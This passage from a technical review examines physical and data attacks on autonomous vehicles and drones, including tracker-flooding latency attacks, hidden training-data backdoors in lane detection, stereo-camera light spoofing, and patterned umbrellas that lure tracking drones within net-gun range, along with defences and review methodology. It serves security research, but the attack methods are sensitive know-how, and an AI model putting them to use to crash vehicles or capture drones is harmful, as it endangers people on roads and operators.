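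The researchers simulated the attack without lasers. They pasted a photograph of a pedestrian into a road scene from the KITTI dataset and added a synthetic cluster of lidar points at the matching position. PointPillars, an object detector, detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car in the scene with 0.43.

Such a simulation can show how the software responds to these sensor data, but not that an attacker can produce them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the weakening of the beam with distance, saturation of the camera's sensor, infrared filters and the timing of lidar pulses. The pasted photograph is also a generous substitute for a laser, which produced a coloured spot in earlier infrared tests on road signs.

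The result may not concern fusion. Khan and colleagues call PointPillars a fusion model in this experiment, but elsewhere in the review they list it among lidar detectors, as Hallyburton and colleagues do. In its standard form, PointPillars takes no camera input, so the pasted pedestrian could not have affected the score. Running the scene with only the photograph and then with only the points would have shown whether both inputs mattered, but the review gives only one combined example and no success rate.

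### Slowing the tracker

Latency attacks slow a detector so that its results can arrive after the car should have braked. Before a detector reports its results, it removes duplicates among overlapping candidate boxes, usually by comparing them in pairs, so doubling the number of boxes roughly quadruples the work. Early latency attacks created large numbers of candidates to slow this step, but many systems limit the number of boxes, which also limits the delay.

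*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) floods the tracker with false objects, which accumulate from frame to frame. A tracker compares every new box from the detector with every object it already follows, and it keeps a lost object for a set number of frames, R, in case something is only blocking the view. If the detector passes on at most D boxes per frame, the tracker can end up with R × D objects and R × D² comparisons per frame. With D = 300 and R = 30, that is 9,000 objects and 2.7 million comparisons, whereas a street with 20 real objects needs only 400 comparisons.

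Trackers usually ignore a box until it has appeared in several consecutive frames, so the attack divides the image into regions and makes false boxes appear in one region until the tracker registers them, then moves to the next. It returns to each region before the tracker deletes the objects there. The perturbation raises the false boxes' confidence and shrinks them, so that fewer overlap enough to count as duplicates. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not the tracker's exact settings.

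On a graphics card found in some autonomous vehicles, the attack raised the processing time of one common detector and tracker from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082. The better of two earlier attacks raised it to 411 milliseconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 14.5 metres in 1,082 milliseconds, which is about its braking distance at that speed.

The team measured the consequences by inserting modelled delays into Apollo in a simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car came to a junction with a stop sign. SlowTrack caused crashes in 95% of runs across four tracking systems, with ten runs of each scenario. The two earlier attacks caused crashes in 20% and 41% of runs, and no car crashed without an attack. The paper's introduction gives SlowTrack's crash rate as 70%, which doesn't match the detailed results.

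The crash rates also don't match the average delays measured on video. One of the earlier attacks slowed a tracker called BoT-SORT to 2,460 milliseconds and caused crashes in 40% to 50% of runs, while SlowTrack slowed another tracker, ByteTrack, to 621 milliseconds and caused crashes in 80% to 90%. The simulations show that delay can cause crashes, but the 95% figure is a poor guide to how often SlowTrack would cause them.

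Ma and colleagues changed the video digitally and did no physical tests. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports a physical version, tested on video filmed from a car's viewpoint during normal driving, slowing down and turning. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 objects in the tracker. Tracking accounted for 99% of the delay and removing duplicate boxes for 1%, which supports targeting the tracker.

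### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker can also corrupt a network before anyone installs it in a car. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, pointed out that developers often reuse models that others have published. They took a trained model, worked backwards through it to generate a trigger pattern, and retrained it to respond to that pattern. In their demonstration, a simulated car drove normally until a particular billboard appeared at the roadside.

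In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assumed instead that the attacker supplies or labels part of the training data. The attacker does not control the training and need not know which lane-detection method the developer will use. Their trigger was two traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one fallen. They found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so it should rarely set off the backdoor by accident.

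In the simpler version, the attacker adds the cones to some training images and draws the lane lines in the wrong direction. Anyone who checks those images can notice the false lines. The second version hides the change from such a check by exploiting the fact that developers shrink images before training. Some shrinking methods use only a fraction of the original pixels. If a method kept one pixel in every block of 16, an attacker could change just those pixels, and the large image would look almost normal while the small one showed something else. Han and colleagues search for an image s₀* that minimizes

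$$\|s_0^*-s_0\|_2+\|\operatorname{scale}(s_0^*)-s_1^t\|_2$$

where s₀ is, for example, an ordinary picture of a right-hand bend and s₁ᵗ is a small picture of a left-hand bend with the cones. The first term keeps the large image looking like the right-hand bend, and its label is correct. After shrinking, the network trains on the left-hand bend with the label for a right-hand one. The attacker has to know the shrinking method, but only a few are in common use, and the attacker can prepare images for each.

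The team tested four lane-detection networks and measured the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel. With the cones in view, clean networks were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on average. Mislabelling 20 of the 3,626 training images raised this to between 15.8 and 24.6 degrees, and mislabelling 100 raised it only slightly more. Without the cones, the corrupted networks did as well as clean ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. In a road test of the hidden version, a small unmanned vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and hit roadside trees. The team gives no success rate for its road tests.

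A backdoor trigger with an exact shape and position can fail as the car's viewpoint changes. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses shapeless spots that resemble mud on the road or the lens. Its attack had a success rate 25.15% higher on average than those of earlier methods. But real mud might set off the backdoor at the wrong time, which could expose it.

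Malware already inside a vehicle can time its interference. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) found in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* that timing was critical. Their malware forced 33 times as many emergency stops as randomly timed attacks and caused accidents in 52.6% of simulated drives.

### Defences

Most defences against these attacks rely on an assumption about what the attacker can't or won't do. The table draws on tests by Cao, Wang and colleagues, Hallyburton and colleagues, and Han and colleagues.

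| Defence | What it assumes about the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching camera and lidar detections | Can't fool both sensors or put false points in line with a real object | Stopped most ordinary injections, but not the cone or frustum attacks |
| CARLO, which rejects an object if many lidar beams seem to pass through it | Puts the false object where beams can reach beyond it | Missed 92% to 100% of frustum attacks |
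| ShadowCatcher, which checks the empty region behind an object | Can't produce a realistic shadow | With fusion networks, missed 58% to 91% of frustum attacks and rejected at least 64% of real objects |
| Smoothing the camera and lidar data | Has not optimized the object against the smoothing | Cut the cone's success rate to 66% |
| Retraining the camera network on altered objects | Will use similar shapes | Cut the success rate of an altered bench from 100% to 69% |
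| Fine-pruning, which removes rarely active neurons | Has a backdoor that depends on those neurons | Removed the lane backdoor only by ruining the network |
| Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which look for a trigger that forces one class | Targets a network that outputs classes | Do not apply to lane detection |

CARLO misses frustum attacks because a real car blocks the beams that would otherwise pass through the false object behind it. An attacker can also make CARLO reject a real car by adding random false points behind it, which make it look as if beams passed through the car. With 200 points, this worked more than 40% of the time on cars 50 metres away.

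Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest adding cameras and lidars at other positions on the car, but the spacing possible on a single vehicle may be too small to defend against frustum attacks. Seen from a second camera 1.5 metres to one side, an object moved from 25 to 32 metres away changes direction by only about 0.75 degrees. A car at 25 metres is about 4 degrees wide, so the boxes would still overlap.

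Ma and colleagues found that adjusting the detector's thresholds did not stop their latency attack, and they left defences against such attacks to future work. Limiting the number of tracked objects would bound the delay, but the system might then track false objects instead of real ones.

To defend against backdoors hidden by image shrinking, Han and colleagues propose first cropping or rotating training images at random, or comparing each image with its shrunken version. They did not test either idea. Neither would catch images with openly false labels, which a person has to find by inspecting the data. If 20 of 3,626 images are poisoned, a random check of 100 misses all of them 57% of the time.

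## Attacks on drones' perception and on detectors that watch from the air

Reviewers use the term "drone attack" for two kinds of attack. The first misleads the drone's own flight, so that it stops, drifts away or comes within the attacker's reach. The second hides a car or a person from a detector that searches aerial images, and leaves the drone's flight unaffected. This detector may run on the drone or on a computer that receives its video. Only attacks on flight meet Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' definition of a system-level attack, which requires a change in what the vehicle does. A hiding attack only has to make the list of detections wrong.

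### False obstacles in front of a flying drone

Many drones measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The software finds the same object in both images and calculates its distance from how far its position differs between them:

$$z=\frac{f\,b}{p_l-p_r}$$

Here z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, b the gap between the lenses, and p_l and p_r the object's horizontal positions in the left and right images. If f is 700 pixels and b is 12 centimetres, a tree whose positions differ by 7 pixels is 12 metres away. If the software wrongly pairs two features whose positions differ by 168 pixels, it reports an obstacle half a metre away.

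In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) caused such wrong pairings with two bright lights. Each light is the brightest spot in the image from one lens, so the software takes the two spots for one object. In one arrangement, this mistake adds the gap between the lights to the gap between the lenses. If the lights are one metre apart and four metres away, and the lenses are 0.12 metres apart, the false obstacle appears at 4 × 0.12 / 1.12 = 0.43 metres. A second version makes the software pair lens flares, the green spots that strong light produces inside a lens.

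The attacker needs no access to the drone and no knowledge of its software. The bright spots fooled all three stereo-depth networks tested, and the flare spots fooled two of them.

The main target was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, whose obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. With the lights seven metres away, the drone stopped in mid-air even though the pilot was pushing the throttle forward. In a mode that follows a person and steers around obstacles, it drifted off course, and shifting the lights from side to side made it shake. Zhou and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that a drone could fly into a real tree because it seems far away, but in these flights the drone braked or drifted instead.

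They give the range as up to 15 metres at night and 8 by day. They count an attack as successful only if the drone reports an obstacle nearer than 6 metres, the distance at which avoidance starts to act. By that rule, the longest night range in their table of distances was 13 metres. At 14 and 15 metres, the drone reported only obstacles more than 10 metres away, which would not make it brake. The daytime tests took place at 4,000 lux, a small fraction of direct sunshine. A brighter background makes the lights less prominent, so 8 metres is probably too high for a sunny day.

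### A patch carried by another drone

Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Flying Adversarial Patches* that an attacker could mount a printed patch on a second drone and so place it anywhere in the victim drone's view. They tested the idea on a publicly available neural network and dataset. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) then tested the attack in flight in a follow-up paper, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*.

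Their target was PULP-Frontnet, a network that estimates where a person is relative to a very small drone, which then follows that person. The attacker picks several false positions for the network to report and prepares several patches. In the notation of the patch objective, the error of patch m for false position k is

$$L_{m,k}=\big\|\bar p_k-f\big(A(x,\delta_m,t_{m,k})\big)\big\|_2$$

where p̄_k is the false position. An ordinary patch has to work at many random placements, whereas here the attacker also optimizes the placement t, because the second drone can fly there. The total loss gives each patch a weight proportional to e^(−L), so the patch that already does best for a false position counts most. For example, two patches with errors of 0.1 and 2.1 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first one goes on to specialize in that position.

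Using gradients to adjust patches and their placements together tends to get stuck on poor placements. Restarting the placement search from random positions lowered the loss by a further 14% but took about ten times as long. During the flight, the attacker calculates which false position would send the victim in the desired direction, turns the right patch towards the victim and moves to the matching place.

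In the flight tests, the attacker carried two patches and tried to lead the victim along a curve that swung half a metre to each side.

| Present during the flight | Victim's average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

The results support a weaker claim than "kidnapping", the term Hanfeld and colleagues use. The attacking drone alone brought the victim only 10 centimetres closer to the path, with a standard deviation of 24 centimetres. The best result came with a person present, and the team explains that this person distracted the victim in the second half of the flight and happened to walk in a way that reduced the error. If the path was shaped like a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would have had an average error of about 0.32 metres. The patch did distract the victim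 from the person, but its drag kept the attacker from flying fast, which limits how well it could lead a victim.

Patches fixed in the surroundings avoid the drag but cannot steer a drone from moment to moment. *RPAU* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses physical patches to fool drones' vision. Hanfeld and colleagues describe other work in which fixed patches made a visual odometry system misjudge how far it had travelled, in simulation and in real-world tests. A drone that flies without a map may have no way to correct such an error.

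### Pulling a tracking drone closer

A drone that follows a person often judges distance by the size of the box that its tracker draws around them. It stores the box's initial size, then flies forward when the box shrinks and backward when it grows. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this rule with a patterned umbrella. The person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern, and the drone approaches until that part looks as large as the person did. The person may be a criminal escaping the police or a victim of stalking by drone.

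An object's apparent length is proportional to its real length divided by its distance. Suppose a drone follows a person 1.8 metres tall from 12 metres away, and its tracker switches to a stretch of the pattern 0.6 metres long. The drone then stops at 12 × 0.6 / 1.8 = 4 metres, where that stretch looks as long as the person did. For the drone to collide, the tracked part has to keep shrinking as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore rendered the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances during the optimization and required a small box at each. The resulting pattern contains progressively finer structures that the tracker can lock onto at closer range.

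Their proof treats the shrinkage as a ratio of lengths, but their digital score measures areas. They write that halving the box would halve the distance, but a box with half the area is still 71% as long, so it would bring the drone only 29% closer.

In the tests where the team had full knowledge of the tracker, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella, rather than flying it, until the tracker's box regained its original size. The runs started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Patterns optimized for a series of distances brought the drone within half a metre every time, against both trackers they were made for, while the simpler patterns never did. The team also reports a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the reach of a net gun, but some runs started closer than that.

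Consumer drones did fly, ten times each, and here the attackers had no knowledge of the tracking software.

| Drone | Distance before the attack | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already there | Already there | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already there | Already there | 80% |

The team chose the 6-metre threshold because it would put the drone within range of *DoubleStar*, so an attacker could combine the two methods. The team also caught the Mini with a net gun and knocked the HoverAir down with the umbrella.

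Only one of the umbrellas fooled the consumer drones. Its pattern, which looks rather like a standing person, was a simpler one that the team had not optimized for a series of distances. In digital tests on the tracker it was made for, this pattern scored 42.0%, where the score is the average rate at which the tracker drew a small, confident box inside the umbrella. An umbrella printed with a plain photograph of the followed person scored 46.3%. Flights with such a photograph would show how much the optimization contributed. However, the photograph's average score over four trackers fell from 36.0% to 12.6% when both the person and the place were new.

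### The Shrestha review and its categories

A hiding attack might place a patch on the roof of a parked car so that the detector fails to detect the car. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, reviewed 107 papers published between January 2017 and July 2026. Only 17 of them are in the group on attacks against aerial detectors. Defences are the largest group, with 24 papers, and much of the rest is ground-level work that aerial methods build on. The total of 107 is therefore a poor measure of how much researchers have tested from the air.

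The review classifies attacks by the medium that carries the perturbation and by application domain. The domains are generic benchmarks, ground-level scenes of pedestrians and vehicles, aerial and satellite images, and systems with several cameras. For drones, the review also separates contact attacks, which the attacker fixes to the target, from non-contact attacks, which reach it from a distance.

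Each paper gets a label for the strongest evidence it reports. R means real aerial images, S means simulation only, G means real images from the ground, and T means that nobody has tested the method from the air and its relevance is inferred from how it works. Shrestha and colleagues allow only R and S papers to support claims about aerial detection.

| Medium | Contact or non-contact | Evidence from the air |
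|---|---|---|
| Flat printed patch | Contact | Real aerial images |
| Texture over a three-dimensional surface | Contact | Simulation |
| Patterned clothing | Contact | None |
| Thermal, or thermal and visible together | Contact | Real aerial images for one method, none for the others |
| Lasers, projected light, shadows | Non-contact | None |

CDUPatch uses one printed pattern to fool visible-light and infrared cameras at once. Sorting attacks only by the kind of light they affect would wrongly group it with laser attacks. The contact axis separates the two, because an attacker using CDUPatch has to reach the vehicle and attach the pattern.

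The line between G and T is less clear. Shrestha and colleagues label laser, shadow and raindrop attacks T, yet they note that other researchers tested these attacks with ground-level cameras, which fits their definition of G. This does not affect their conclusions about detection from the air, but anyone counting the G labels would underestimate the ground-level evidence.

### Altitude and look-down angle

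A drone's view of a car depends on the drone's altitude and the camera's look-down angle, which is how far below the horizon the camera points. At 90 degrees, the camera points straight down.

Doubling a camera's altitude above a car halves the car's length in the image but leaves the roof the same shape, so an attacker can prepare by optimizing the patch at different sizes. Changing the viewing angle also changes the patch's apparent shape. A flat patch on the roof appears at full length from straight above, but at a look-down angle of 30 degrees it shrinks to half its length in one direction, because sin 30° = 0.5. A patch on the car's side is invisible from straight above but appears at 87% of its height at 30 degrees. Optimizing the roof patch at different sizes doesn't account for these changes, and the attacker might do better to choose another surface.

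Most aerial methods model changes in viewpoint only as changes in scale. They optimize the patch over a range of sizes and fix its position in advance, usually on the target's roof. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this mainly to the available data. The common aerial datasets contain mostly images taken from nearly straight above, where mainly the target's size changes, and most of them don't record the camera's altitude or direction. Simulators provide both, but the results may not carry over to real flights. Attackers also have practical reasons to ignore the angle, because they can't easily predict where someone else's drone will be and a printed patch stays where it is.

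Scaling the patch helps a good deal but does not cancel the effect of altitude. A method that the review calls RSI MultiScale adjusts the patch to the recorded height. Its success rate against the detector YOLOv3 fell from 96% at 25 to 40 metres to 87.26% at 105 to 120 metres, so failures roughly tripled. A car covers about 12 times fewer pixels at the middle of the higher range than at the middle of the lower one, and the patch loses detail in the same proportion. Haze and motion blur may add to the loss. The choice of detector mattered far more than altitude, with the same method succeeding 92.65% of the time overall on YOLOv3 and 60.16% on YOLOv5.

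A few researchers consider the camera's angle. In a 2024 paper by Cui and colleagues, people marked the four corners of each car's roof by hand, and software bent the patch to fit the roof as seen from each viewpoint, but the patch stayed on the roof. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Samridha Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas account for the camera's perspective, viewing angle and distance, and for changes in brightness. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera found no method that chooses which surface to put the patch on according to how steeply the camera looks down.

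Adversarial camouflage may solve the problem because it covers every surface of the car, but researchers have mostly tested it from the side, and flat patches from overhead. The widest camouflage test in the review, on a texture called FCA, placed the simulated camera between 0 and 50 degrees above the horizontal. The results therefore do not show which attack would better hide a car from a drone that moves between those views.

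### Why the review does not rank the attacks

Shrestha and colleagues list each method's reported performance but decline to rank the methods. The papers use different datasets, detectors, patch sizes and physical tests, and they measure success differently. Some report an attack success rate, while others report the fall in average precision.

An attack's effect can depend heavily on the dataset alone. In 2021, Lu and colleagues designed a patch to hide aircraft from YOLOv3. It lowered the detector's average precision from 93.1% to 44.9% on one dataset, more than twice the drop on either of the other two (88.1% to 64.2% and 92.0% to 71.8%).

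Ranking attacks by success rate could also place more careful work lower. The method of Cui and colleagues had success rates of 38.50% and 20.83% on YOLOv3, far below those of RSI MultiScale, but they reported results by viewing angle, and most others did not. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) states that printed patches achieve over 80% success against small drones' vision. Several success rates in the review by Shrestha and colleagues are well below that.

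Many early attacks on aerial detectors were tested only digitally. Lian, Mei and colleagues noted this gap in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) and set out to hide aircraft physically. Later physical tests often use a model car, as in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024), which matches a patch's colours to its surroundings. In digital tests, the matched patch came within two percentage points of an ordinary one. In the physical test it did slightly better, leaving the detector with a mean average precision of 27.4%, compared with 30.8% for the ordinary patch.

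The patch design that works best in digital tests can be the wrong choice for a physical attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a vehicle with patches placed around it. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the surrounding patches were stronger in digital tests, but the patches on the vehicle worked better once printed and placed.

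### Mostly one family of detectors

Shrestha and colleagues identified a specific detector architecture in 26 of the 107 papers they collected. Versions of YOLO appear in 21 of the 26, Faster R-CNN in 10, transformer-based detectors in 4 and SSD in 3, with some papers testing several. Twenty-six seems low for a collection about object detection, so each detector's share is more informative than its count.

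YOLO is easy to obtain, and developers often retrain it on drone images. It also suits the usual attack, in which a patch lowers a detection score. In versions up to YOLOv7, the patch can lower the objectness score. YOLOv8 has no such score, so the attacker lowers the highest class score instead. Some transformer-based detectors predict the whole set of objects at once and have no comparable score at each location. There are too few tests of these detectors to conclude that they are safer.

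According to the review, none of the papers it collects makes a controlled comparison of whether attacking objectness works better than attacking the class. But Thys and colleagues, whose paper the review lists, did compare the two at ground level, and their objectness patch hid far more people than their class patch. No one has tested whether the same gap exists for small cars seen from above.

### Light attacks from the ground

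No paper in the collection demonstrates a laser, projection, shadow or raindrop attack against a camera in the air. Shrestha and colleagues give three reasons why such attacks are difficult. Light from a spreading source weakens with the square of the distance, so a projector that works at 5 metres delivers one four-hundredth of the intensity at 100 metres. The aircraft, the light and the target all move, which makes aiming much harder than on the ground. Finally, an attacker cannot reach the lens to stick something on it.

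The review's category is empty only for object detection, the subject of the review. In 2021, *DoubleStar* had already used light against the stereo cameras of a flying drone, but it attacked the drone's distance estimates and shone the light directly into the lenses from a few metres away. The three obstacles still apply to surveillance from 100 metres up.

### Defences

Shrestha and colleagues compare 14 papers on defences, only one of which tested its method on aerial images. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, treat a patch as something that blocks the view of an object, and their network tries to remove it before the image reaches the detector. The network needs no examples of adversarial patches in training and doesn't have to be retrained when developers change the detector. Pathak and colleagues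 tested it digitally and physically.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* reports that this approach reduces attack success by about 30%. An attack that originally succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed 50% of the time if the reduction is in percentage points, or 56% if it is relative to the original rate. The survey also notes that no standard benchmark for small drones includes physical attacks, so the figure is hard to compare with other results.

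All 14 papers tested only flat patches. None measured how protection changes with altitude or look-down angle, and only three reported how much computation their defence needs. One defence roughly doubles the processing time, another adds 8%, and the third was built for small onboard computers. The extra computation matters less if the drone sends its video to the ground for analysis.

Onboard networks usually run at reduced numerical precision to save memory and power, but no paper in the comparison reports how well its defence works at that precision. The attack by Hanfeld and colleagues suggests that precision could matter. They optimized patches at fixed placements and tested them on the reduced-precision network that their drone used. Patches made on the full-precision network were less effective, with an average error of 0.401, compared with 0.162 for patches made on the reduced-precision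 network. A defence tuned at full precision might lose effectiveness in a similar way.

Some defences for drones check whether a tracked object behaves as expected. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard, which checks whether the tracker's box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the basic adversarial umbrella, but in only 2.8% after the team optimized the pattern to keep the box human-shaped. VOGUES, which also compares the tracker with a separate detector and an estimate of the person's pose, still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases against a pattern designed to evade it. But it also raised an alarm in 66.3% of cases with an ordinary umbrella, so a drone that relied on it would often stop following people carrying harmless umbrellas.

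The DJI Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre in its ten flights. Xie and colleagues suspect that it checks the state of its tracking before acting on it, and that the two lighter drones lack such a check and chase the shrinking box at high speed.

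## How the reviews select attacks and sort them by target model

The number of attacks a review reports against a target depends on which papers the reviewers included and what they counted as one entry. The table compares five reviews of attacks on vehicles.

| Review | Scope | Years | Papers | Main inclusion rule | Unit coded | Top-level categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | AI components of self-driving road vehicles | 2017–2021 | 53 | Attack is feasible outside the digital image, or the paper defends against such an attack | Each pairing of a paper with a component | Target component, goal, attack vector, attacker's knowledge, level of evaluation; separate ones for defences |
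| Chi and colleagues | Physical attacks on driving perception | 2020–2024 | 51 | Physical attack from a prominent conference | The paper | Attack scene, sensor or network, task (11), form (8) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones | 2015–2025 | 121 | Vehicle has separate modules, not an end-to-end or foundation model | The path of an error through the vehicle | 34 attack types |
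| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | Attacks on deep learning in any autonomous vehicle | 2017–January 2024 | 21 | Attack targets a deep-learning model and makes a running vehicle fail | The paper, with several values allowed per category | 12 categories, from vehicle type to system-level result |
| Khan and colleagues | Perception in road vehicles | 2019–2025 | 48 | Paper attacks or defends perception, or analyses sensor manipulation | The paper for seven dimensions, the mechanism for 20 methods | Seven dimensions, plus three media, six classes and 20 methods |

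At least six of the 21 papers in the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues are also among Khan and colleagues' 48, including *SlowTrack* and the papers on the dirty-road patch and the altered traffic cone. The others include papers on attacks against drones, which Khan and colleagues leave out, and papers on attacks against end-to-end models.

An older approach sorts attacks by medium, the thing that carries the perturbation. Chi and colleagues describe a 2022 review by Wei and colleagues that covered physical attacks on computer vision in general and classified them by five forms and six tasks. Chi and colleagues count only seven papers in that review on black-box physical attacks against driving perception, and they expanded the scheme to eight forms and 11 tasks. The review of aerial attacks by Shrestha and colleagues also sorts by medium. Sorting this way shows what an attacker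 has to make or carry, but it groups a patch on a road with a patch on a pedestrian's shirt.

The 2025 NIST taxonomy is the closest thing to a common reference. Several of these reviews have columns that match its distinctions between evasion and poisoning and between levels of attacker knowledge. But it covers AI systems in general, so reviewers of vehicle attacks have to devise their own categories for lanes, lidar or planning. They also borrow from other fields. Shen and colleagues took their definitions of attacker knowledge from a review of attacks on speech recognition by Abdullah and colleagues, whom Khan and colleagues also credit for theirs.

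### From 9,748 papers to 21

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched three databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word such as "autonomous" or "unmanned", a word for a vehicle or its use, and either "attack" or "adversarial". They left "deep learning" and "system-level" out of the search terms because requiring them might have excluded relevant papers.

The query was very broad. Its search terms for vehicles include "space", "delivery" and "construction", so a paper on automated detection of attacks against a delivery service would match. Not all of the 9,748 results are about attacking vehicles, so we can't conclude from the final 21 that only 0.2% of papers on such attacks test a whole vehicle.

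| Step | Papers left | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | 9,748 | |
| Filter by journal or conference | 1,125 | −88% |
| Reading titles | 83 | −93% |
| Reading abstracts | 30 | −64% |
| Following references and citations | 50 | +20 papers |
| Reading in full | 21 | −58% |

The first filter removed most of the papers before anyone read their titles. The team ranked journals and conferences by how often they appeared in the results, kept the 50 most frequent, and dropped those without a security-related word in their names. They then restored prominent venues from their own list. The "kidnapping" attack on a person-following drone was published at a small robotics symposium, which would probably fail this filter, so that paper probably entered at a later step.

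That later step was snowballing, in which reviewers follow a paper's references and look up the papers that cite it. It supplied 20 of the 50 papers the team read in full. The team checked only the first two pages of Google Scholar results for citing papers and did not repeat the process for the papers it added.

Three exclusion rules then reduced the 50 papers to 21:

- The attack must target a deep-learning model. This excluded the laser attack by Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues that removes lidar points before they reach a network.
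- The researchers must have run an autonomous system, not just a dataset or a camera on a car driven by a person. This excluded *DeepBillboard*, although the team had used that paper to tune the search. It also excluded the only two studies of ships.
- The paper must report a system-level failure. This excluded attacks that fooled a vehicle's model when the researchers did not report what the vehicle then did.

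The first rule can exclude attacks with serious physical effects. In a test by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, a lidar attack made a car hit an inflatable car. The attack appeared too late to be included, but the rule would have excluded it anyway because the car's detector did not use a neural network.

Because of the third rule, the 21 papers cannot show how often attacks fail to affect a vehicle. The simulated stop-sign tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues qualified because their redesigned attack worked, but a paper that reported only harmless attacks would be excluded. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call for research into why some attacks on models do not lead to system failures, though their rule would exclude some of that research.

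They began coding with ten categories from two general surveys of adversarial machine learning and added others as they read, such as the system under attack and the system-level result. At least two assessors read and coded each paper, then settled their differences in 12 weekly meetings. To look for gaps, they compared the results with a list of vehicle types, models and simulators that they had generated with GPT-4-turbo and checked by hand. The final version of the review appeared in June 2026, more than two years after its search period ended.

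### From 124 papers to 48

Khan and colleagues ran a much narrower search, using terms such as "LiDAR spoofing", "camera spoofing", "radar spoofing", "multi-sensor fusion" and "AV perception attacks". They searched security, computer vision, robotics and networking venues through several databases, followed citations backward and forward, and found 124 candidate papers.

They first screened abstracts and introductions for relevance, then kept only papers from 2019 to 2025, which ruled out the early sticker attacks on stop signs and the first billboard backdoor. After reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 48, or 39% of their candidates. A search for "LiDAR spoofing" returns few papers about anything else, so this share doesn't mean their criteria were looser than those of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues.

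The search terms also influenced the results. Three contain "spoofing" and none include localization, prediction or planning, so a search like this will mostly find attacks that change sensor data, whatever else researchers have published.

Khan and colleagues coded each paper on seven dimensions:

- the sensor
- the stage at which the attack interferes
- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's knowledge
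- the attack surface, either the physical world or the sensor
- the test environment
- whether the paper proposes sensor fusion as a defence

They separately sorted the attacks into 20 methods. Two methods count as different if they use a different medium, target a different perception module or exploit a different physical principle. For example, a sticker on a sign and an image projected onto it both attack sign recognition, but through different media. Lasers and electromagnetic interference can both add false lidar points, but they count as separate methods because the physical principles differ.

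One paper can contribute to several methods, so adding up the papers under each method would count some of them more than once. Khan and colleagues describe the coding as iterative, but in that description they don't mention a second coder or a procedure for settling disputes. They do state their rule for separating methods, so someone else could repeat the coding and compare the results.

### Drawing the path of an error

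Zhang and colleagues searched specific venues in security, software, machine learning and robotics, and coded each attack as a graph. The nodes represent the attack, errors inside the vehicle, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each link has a condition, such as the camera's data outweighing the other sensors' data when the vehicle combines them.

Nodes also have attributes, including how precisely the attacker controls the error and whether the error lasts from frame to frame. Written rules set some of these values. For instance, if an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity can be no higher than "medium", although a later tracking step can raise it again.

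Two experts drew each graph independently, compared their versions and agreed on one. They also corrected graphs using comments from 15 other specialists. The review prints one representative graph for each attack type, so a reader can't see how much the papers within a type differ.

### Four meanings of "target model"

A reviewer who sorts attacks by target can mean at least four things.

| Sorting by | Example categories | Attacks it puts together | Attacks it separates |
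|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | YOLO, PointPillars | Hiding a stop sign and hiding a pedestrian from the same detector | Hiding a stop sign from YOLO and from Faster R-CNN |
| Task | Sign recognition, depth estimation, lane detection | A sticker and a laser spot on the same sign | A patch that hides a car and one that makes it seem farther away |
| Module | Perception, localization, planning | A hidden pedestrian and a bent lane | A false obstacle and a false estimate of the car's position |
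| Pipeline stage | Input, processing, fusion | A printed patch and a laser aimed at a lidar | A changed camera image and corrupted training data |

*SlowTrack*, the attack that floods a tracker with false objects, has a different label under each classification. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list its targets as four trackers, one combined with YOLOv5, and its module as perception. By task, it is an attack on object tracking. Khan and colleagues place it at the processing stage, and their table of modules lists it under "processing time", which is an effect of the attack, not a module.

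### Architecture

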